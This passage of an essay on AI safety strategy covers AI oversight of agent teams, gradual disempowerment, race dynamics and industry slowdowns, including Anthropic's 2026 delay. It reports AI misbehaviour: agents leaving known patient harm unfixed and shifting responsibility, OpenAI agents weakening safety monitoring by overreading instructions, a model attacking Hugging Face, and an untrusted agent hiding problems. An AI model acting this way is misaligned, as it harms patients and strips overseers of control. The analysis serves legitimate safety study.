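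Agents in the sepsis teams were less likely to test the finished program. When they noticed that it would harm patients, they were less likely to fix it, and sometimes treated fixing it as somebody else's job. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The evidence was weaker in the news task, where the same differences consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

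Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system didn't close the gap in the sepsis task either. The most reliable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with the authority to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first.

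An oversight agency could copy this by making one agent responsible for the whole picture. But if that agent were untrustworthy, it would have more power to hide problems than any other agent. Agents at OpenAI have already weakened the company's safety monitoring after taking routine instructions as permission, ABC News reported in October 2026. A person could hold the final authority instead, but would depend on the agents' summaries. All the models in the study were Anthropic's, so other companies' models might behave differently.

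### Tools for small groups

Even if all four kinds of tool work as intended, they could help a small group seize power. Forethought gives this warning about coordination tools. Rulers have always needed the cooperation of officials, soldiers and informers, any of whom might refuse an order or leak a plan. A group with reliable AI for planning, monitoring and enforcement would need the cooperation of far fewer people.

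Commitment tools, which would use AI to enforce promises that nobody can take back, carry a more specific danger. They could let two rivals safely promise not to race, but they could also let one rival credibly threaten to do something terrible unless the other met its demands. A threat that succeeds never has to be carried out, so others may hurry to make theirs first. Designers could try to build tools that enforce only agreements that every party has signed, but a party may still sign out of fear.

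Forethought also worries that humanity might lock in choices before it is wise enough to make them. A treaty that AI enforced forever could preserve the mistakes of the people who wrote it. An expiry date would reduce this danger but also make the treaty less reassuring, since each side would worry about what its rival was preparing to do once the treaty ended. A limit that lapses unless the parties renew it every few years seems a reasonable compromise for AI, because the technology changes so fast that any specific limit will soon be outdated.

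### Losing control without a takeover

A deeper objection is that people could lose control of their institutions even without a clique, a scheming AI or a broken promise. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and civil servants, so it has reasons to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content. Those reasons weaken if AI does most of the work. People may still have the vote, but they will find it harder to use well if they no longer understand what the government does.

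People could lose control of their institutions without anyone intending it. A ministry might adopt AI advice because it is better than its staff's, then hire fewer analysts, and in ten years have nobody who could tell whether the advice had become worse. Each step is sensible, and a ministry that refused would fall behind. Losing influence in one area can also make it harder to keep in others. Companies that need few workers can spend their money on influencing politics, and governments that depend on those companies for revenue have less reason to listen to voters. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be a permanent loss of human influence, which they count as an existential catastrophe.

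This argument is serious but much harder to test than a claim about forecasting scores. Countries that depend on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since governments that don't need their citizens' taxes often respond less to what their citizens want. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and stayed one, so strong institutions may be able to resist this effect if they are in place before the oil money arrives.

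Using AI for governance could speed up the loss of human influence, because it replaces human judgement in the institutions that are supposed to protect that influence. It could also slow the loss by giving voters influence that only well-funded groups used to have, for example by explaining a 2,000-page law or finding the clause that a lobbyist inserted. Much depends on whether people use AI to understand decisions or to make decisions for them.

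Refusing to use AI wouldn't preserve human control either. Agents already contribute more working time to OpenAI's research than people do, so a regulator that relied on people alone would have to follow research that the company's own staff could no longer read in full. It would probably accept summaries written by the company's AI, and so would depend on an AI it hadn't chosen and couldn't check.

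A regulator that uses AI will usually have to buy it from one of the few companies it regulates. That gives the supplier a chance to influence its own supervision, through the model's advice or by threatening to withdraw the model. The regulator could put the same question to models from competing developers and investigate where they disagree, though models trained on similar data may share mistakes. It could run an open-weight model on its own computers so that no supplier could alter it or switch it off, though that model will be some months behind the best. It could also have officials decide a sample of cases without AI to maintain their skills, as airline pilots practise flying by hand. This would take time and money every year, and a government looking for savings would be tempted to cut it.

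## Will developers spend AI labour on safety and slow down when they need to?

AI can help with alignment, defence or government only if somebody puts it to work on them. Cotra thinks that if the plan fails, the most likely reason is that AI companies never put AI to work on these problems on a large scale. She told 80,000 Hours that the companies make no numerical claims about how much of their AI or human labour will go to safety at the critical time. They will also be under enormous pressure to stay ahead of competitors. A company whose AI systems could do the work of 100,000 very capable people might assign the equivalent of 100 to safety.

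Suppose that company previously had 100 safety researchers and 1,000 capability researchers, all human. It could truthfully announce that the AI systems had doubled its safety workforce, even though they had also made its capability workforce about 100 times as large.

### What companies have promised and disclosed

The best-known promise of this kind is OpenAI's 2023 pledge to give its superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Even if OpenAI had kept this promise, the team's share would have shrunk as the company grew. If OpenAI's computing power rose tenfold, the pledged amount would be 2% of the new total.

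OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, when Sutskever and Leike resigned. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team never got close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests.

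Later statements have been vaguer. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying AI's risks, addressing them and informing the public. That could mean 5% or 50%. According to a comment under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Anthropic has also been moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to safety.

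*Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (Piper, 2026) cites a report by OpenAI that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding models internally rose 100-fold in six months, so the share must have started at 1% or less. Cotra worries that large corporations are bad at changing direction suddenly, and would like them to raise safety's share of AI labour gradually as models improve. OpenAI's figure suggests that a company can change direction very quickly when it expects to benefit.

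Cotra would like companies to report how they divide human labour, the running of AI models, and the further training of those models between safety and capabilities. Honest reports would be hard to get, because a company that wants a better figure can relabel its work, and some work does belong under both headings, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did. Enforcing a law that required half of all computing power to go to safety would take inspectors with enough technical knowledge to question team leaders about their work, and governments don't have many such people. Companies could instead agree among themselves on a minimum share for safety, so that none lost its relative position, but Cotra expects that to run into antitrust law.

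### Why competitors trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the pressure from competitors. In its model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions take time, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Every team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

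Suppose everyone knows how skilled everyone else is, and the best team leads the next by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the team behind can just overtake it by choosing s − Δ. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to the team behind, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. It will therefore overtake unless

s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can't be any safer than that. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity between the teams (e = 1), it accepts an 80% risk of disaster. If the teams mind losing half as much (e = 0.5), it accepts a 60% risk.

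More rivals make the race more dangerous because the two best teams are likely to be closer in skill. If each team's skill is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the best team's average lead is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. The table shows the average risk of disaster under these assumptions.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Risk if nobody knows any team's skill, even their own | Risk if everyone knows every team's skill |
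|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

The risks are this high because the example lets a team make up for a total lack of skill by skipping every precaution, so the comparisons are more informative than the levels. The risk is higher when teams know where they stand. Cutting a few precautions only slightly improves a team's chance of winning if it doesn't know its position, but a team that knows it is just behind can see exactly which cut would put it in front, and the leader knows this too.

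AI developers are closer to the right-hand column, since public benchmarks show roughly who is ahead. The model concerns knowledge of skill in a race where nobody can make an agreement, so its result is not an argument against inspections. Inspections can show that a rival is keeping its promise to hold back, which can make it safe to hold back as well, as in the stag hunt.

In the model, AI labour could also ease a race. If AI halves the time that precautions take, the leader can fit twice as many precautions into the same lead. With two teams and complete enmity, the average risk then falls from 67% to 42%. If AI also halves the lead by helping the team behind to catch up, the risk goes back to 67%.

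In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

### Does the plan make the race worse?

Talk of using AI for safety could give an excuse to people who want to build dangerous AI anyway. It could also make people complacent about how much work humans still have to do before they can hand any of it over to AI. Carlsmith responds to the first concern by saying that people should judge whether the idea is sound separately from how others might misuse it, and look for other ways to prevent the misuse. He responds to the second by asking for detailed plans instead of a vague hope that AI systems will solve the problem.

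These replies are reasonable for a philosopher assessing an idea, but less reassuring to someone who has to predict what companies will do with it. If a sound plan reliably leads companies to take more risk, that added risk is one of the plan's effects.

Piper's essay gives critics some support. It describes companies responding to serious misbehaviour by their models, such as the attack on Hugging Face, while planning to hand AI development to AI. People would end up reading reports the systems wrote about their own work. Piper thinks the public would try to stop this plan if they understood it.

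But companies mostly give reasons other than safety for automating AI research. In a passage Piper quotes, OpenAI says that automated research will produce models that improve human welfare and advance its mission. A company that expects to cure diseases and earn a great deal of money would probably automate its research even if nobody had proposed using AI for safety.

The superalignment team is better evidence that the plan serves as cover. OpenAI got credit in 2023 for promising the team computing power and then, according to Leike and Fortune's sources, withheld much of it. Even this doesn't show that the promise made OpenAI move faster. The evidence on complacency is mixed. Anthropic relies on AI for safety work as openly as any company, yet its chief executive has called for the whole industry to slow down. So the plan hasn't stopped everyone who believes in it from worrying. It may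 still have persuaded some of them to keep building when they would otherwise have stopped, though nobody has evidence about how many.

### Between full speed and a full stop

Carlsmith also considers the objection that using AI for safety distracts people from restraint. He answers that the work isn't a distraction because it deserves a substantial share of effort, but this assumes what the critics deny. A better answer is that restraint and the use of AI for safety make each other more useful.

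Cotra thinks of a race as a world in which nearly 100% of AI labour goes into making more and better AI, a complete stop as one in which 0% does, and anything in between as a partial pause. A company could move from 95% to 60% without switching anything off, and use the freed labour for alignment, biological defence or negotiations with rivals. This also answers the question of what people would do with the time a pause gives them.

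She hopes for a pause just before an intelligence explosion, when AI begins to improve itself very fast. But she would rather move forward slowly than stop for ten years, since restarting could bring a sudden jump. She also thinks it may be worth advancing capabilities slightly further if developers can steer them, for example towards AI that is much better at biological defence but still easy to control.

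A cautious company with a small lead could do a lot this way. Suppose it is three months ahead of its rivals and keeps that lead until its next model would be too dangerous to build. It then stops capability research and puts all its AI systems to work on alignment. If they match 10,000 good researchers working at ten times human speed, they do 25,000 researcher-years of work before the rivals catch up. They might solve important problems, or demonstrate dangers that persuade the rivals to stop too.

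Those three months are worth less than they seem. Each AI researcher gets through only two and a half years of consecutive work, a tenth of one of Soares's 25-year chains. If people have to check every result, the research can go only as fast as they can check it. A spy could end the lead in an afternoon by copying the model, and the company's main contribution would then be giving a less careful rival a better model. The company also has to pay for the chips while it has no new product to sell, and recognise the right moment to stop. It could prepare for some of this in advance by improving its security, choosing the research questions and getting its board and investors to agree to the pause.

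### The costs and limits of restraint

Carlsmith calls this kind of pause "burning a lead". Its great advantage is that one company can do it without anyone's permission, but it lasts only as long as the lead. A company could also drop out of the race and publish safety research for everyone to use, but the companies that stay in will go on creating the danger.

Restraint that covers everyone would last longer and have greater downsides. In his essay on the subject, Carlsmith starts with an ideal case in which everyone slows down and nothing else goes wrong, so the only downside is a longer wait for the benefits of safe superintelligence. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year, and he puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1% a year. If safe superintelligence removed both risks, another year's delay would be worthwhile for someone who cares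 mainly about humanity's survival if it lowered the risk from misaligned AI by about 0.1 percentage points, while someone who cares mainly about the people now alive would need a reduction of about 1 percentage point.

He thinks alignment researchers could easily achieve this for several years, though perhaps not for decades. He therefore disagrees with people who would keep AI development paused until someone has a formal proof of safety. Once another year of research barely lowers the risk, waiting for certainty does more harm than good, even if the remaining risk is uncomfortable.

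An agreement strong enough to stop every developer might put dangerous power in the hands of whoever enforces it, while a partial agreement might let an authoritarian government take the lead. Inspectors can count chips, but they would find it hard to tell whether a few researchers had discovered a better training method. Carlsmith is more hopeful about laws within one country. Governments already make airlines and nuclear power plants prove that they are safe, and he thinks it reasonable to ask at least as much of a company whose AI might kill everyone.

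He also expects AI to help less with restraint than with alignment research, since restraint depends on what politicians and voters decide. But he still thinks a pause is likely enough to plan for. He says that if people admit humanity might need to slow down to survive, but oppose any effort to make slowing down possible, their plan for that situation is to die.

### The case for stopping before the attempt

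Some critics would stop much earlier than Cotra. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) sets out the view of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group he works for. The group thinks the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American companies should resume only if China seems determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they can without losing. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, even with AI speeding up safety research, which is far longer than the American lead over China.

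The argument for delaying a pause is that AI will be more useful later, so a month's pause will achieve more then. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) objects to a common version of this, in which a company has to stop only when outside auditors reject its argument that its next model is safe. Waiting until the last safe moment is a bad idea even for a company that knows exactly when that is, because stopping may be harder than expected. Researchers also don't know how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Westover expects disputes over the auditors' judgements and strong pressure to continue, so companies might carry on as before with the auditors' approval.

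Time may also be short. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) thinks superintelligence could well arrive by early 2028. If it does, and the leading company doesn't solve alignment during the intelligence explosion, avoiding catastrophe will often require a pause or a very sharp slowdown within the next 6 to 12 months.

A strong argument for stopping early is that it protects people if they misjudge when AI becomes uncontrollable. But an early stop has to last longer, because people would begin the work with less capable AI assistants, and each extra year gives governments another chance to abandon the agreement. This is partly why Carlsmith wants a pause to leave room for research on real AI systems, including research done by AI. Supporters of an early stop could accept that. Lifland's proposal doesn't require people to switch off the models they already have, and those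 models are good enough to do much of the experimental work on known failures. The disagreement is harder to resolve with critics who think no research on present kinds of AI will help, because in their view such assistants would be no use.

### Anthropic slows down

On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This was the first good test of whether a leading developer would slow down by choice. Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then met, and wanted time to improve both, especially the protection of its models against theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that Anthropic would extend it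 if necessary.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making AI more capable. It has paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures can keep up, as Eadicicco reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

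Amodei doesn't want to stop AI development altogether. He thinks stopping is infeasible, would risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and would deny people its benefits. He believes AI can be built safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Staying ahead gives the company influence through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice.

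He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic leads others into both races, and that this isn't worth it if even the safest company's practices are woefully inadequate.

The comment about Anthropic's staff moves illustrates the company's position with numbers. Suppose the chance that things go well is 80% if Anthropic builds superintelligence in a hurry and 60% if somebody else does. Stopping alone then looks like a bad bet. But Anthropic could stay in the race and still lose. If it has a one-in-three chance of being first, the overall chance that things go well is about 67%, so taking part adds about seven percentage points instead of 20. If its presence makes everybody hurry enough to lower both probabilities by seven points, that gain disappears, apart from any improvement in how its rivals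 behave.

### What did the delay achieve?

The AI Futures Project estimated how much Anthropic's measures would delay various milestones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's model to estimate the effect on when superintelligence arrives. The table includes the longer 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
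|---|---|---|
| Pretraining six weeks late, other research continuing | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | AI research fully automated | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Nearly all office work automated | about 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-to-90-day wait | AI research fully automated | about 2 months |
| 60-to-90-day wait | Nearly all office work automated | 3.5–5 months |
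| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |

On this estimate, a six-week delay holds up dangerous capabilities by only about a twentieth of its length. The figure is this low mainly because of the assumption that the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Its researchers can keep improving their methods in November and December, then use the improvements in January to recover most of the lost time. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher than two or three days.

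The estimates for the waiting periods assume that companies apply them to every new model while AI development accelerates, which is more than Anthropic has promised. The waits have a limited effect because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from the same group's modelling, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

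The six-week delay may give the rest of the world two or three more days, but Anthropic's purpose was to have better security and alignment in place before training began. Six weeks of that work could be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same day as before. For example, preventing one theft of a frontier model might protect a lead of several months. Whether the delay was worthwhile therefore depends mostly on what Anthropic does with the six weeks, which outsiders can't yet see.

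They also can't be sure how much the company gave up. Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and was using its chips for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Someone replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. The independent evaluators whom Anthropic has begun to admit could resolve this by publishing how it used its computing power before and during the delay.

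Others find the measures far too small. After Amodei's first essay, the mathematician Olle Häggström compared the industry to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing down to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) writes that he should have said 85 instead of 50. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already noted in September that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public, which went ahead in November.

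Under Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, one would expect about this much restraint. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer with a lead that short can spend part of it on safety and stay ahead, but it can't take the years that Lifland thinks necessary unless its rivals slow down too.

### Slowing down together

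Rival developers say they are willing to slow down. When Amodei first called for a slower pace in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day (Parekh, 2026, *'All Together Now' in AI*). Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, had dissented two days earlier. Agreeing in public is easy, and in a stag hunt it may even help, but each company still needs a reason to believe the others.

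OpenAI's Pachocki has proposed that developers commit to common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that this would be good but that companies could cheat by making a model that scores badly on the chosen measure and is still extremely capable.

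National limits could come before an international agreement. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable models to imitate and fewer discoveries to steal. This answers part of the usual objection that China would overtake, because the American lead would shrink less than if Chinese companies kept their current pace. Chinese researchers could still make discoveries of their own.

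Lifland's group prefers to cap the computing power companies may use for AI research and development. Such a cap could also increase the share of AI labour spent on safety, if it applied only to capability research and let companies use the spare chips for alignment. Inspectors would then have to distinguish capability research from alignment research, and Cotra sees this difficulty in any law about how companies divide their work.
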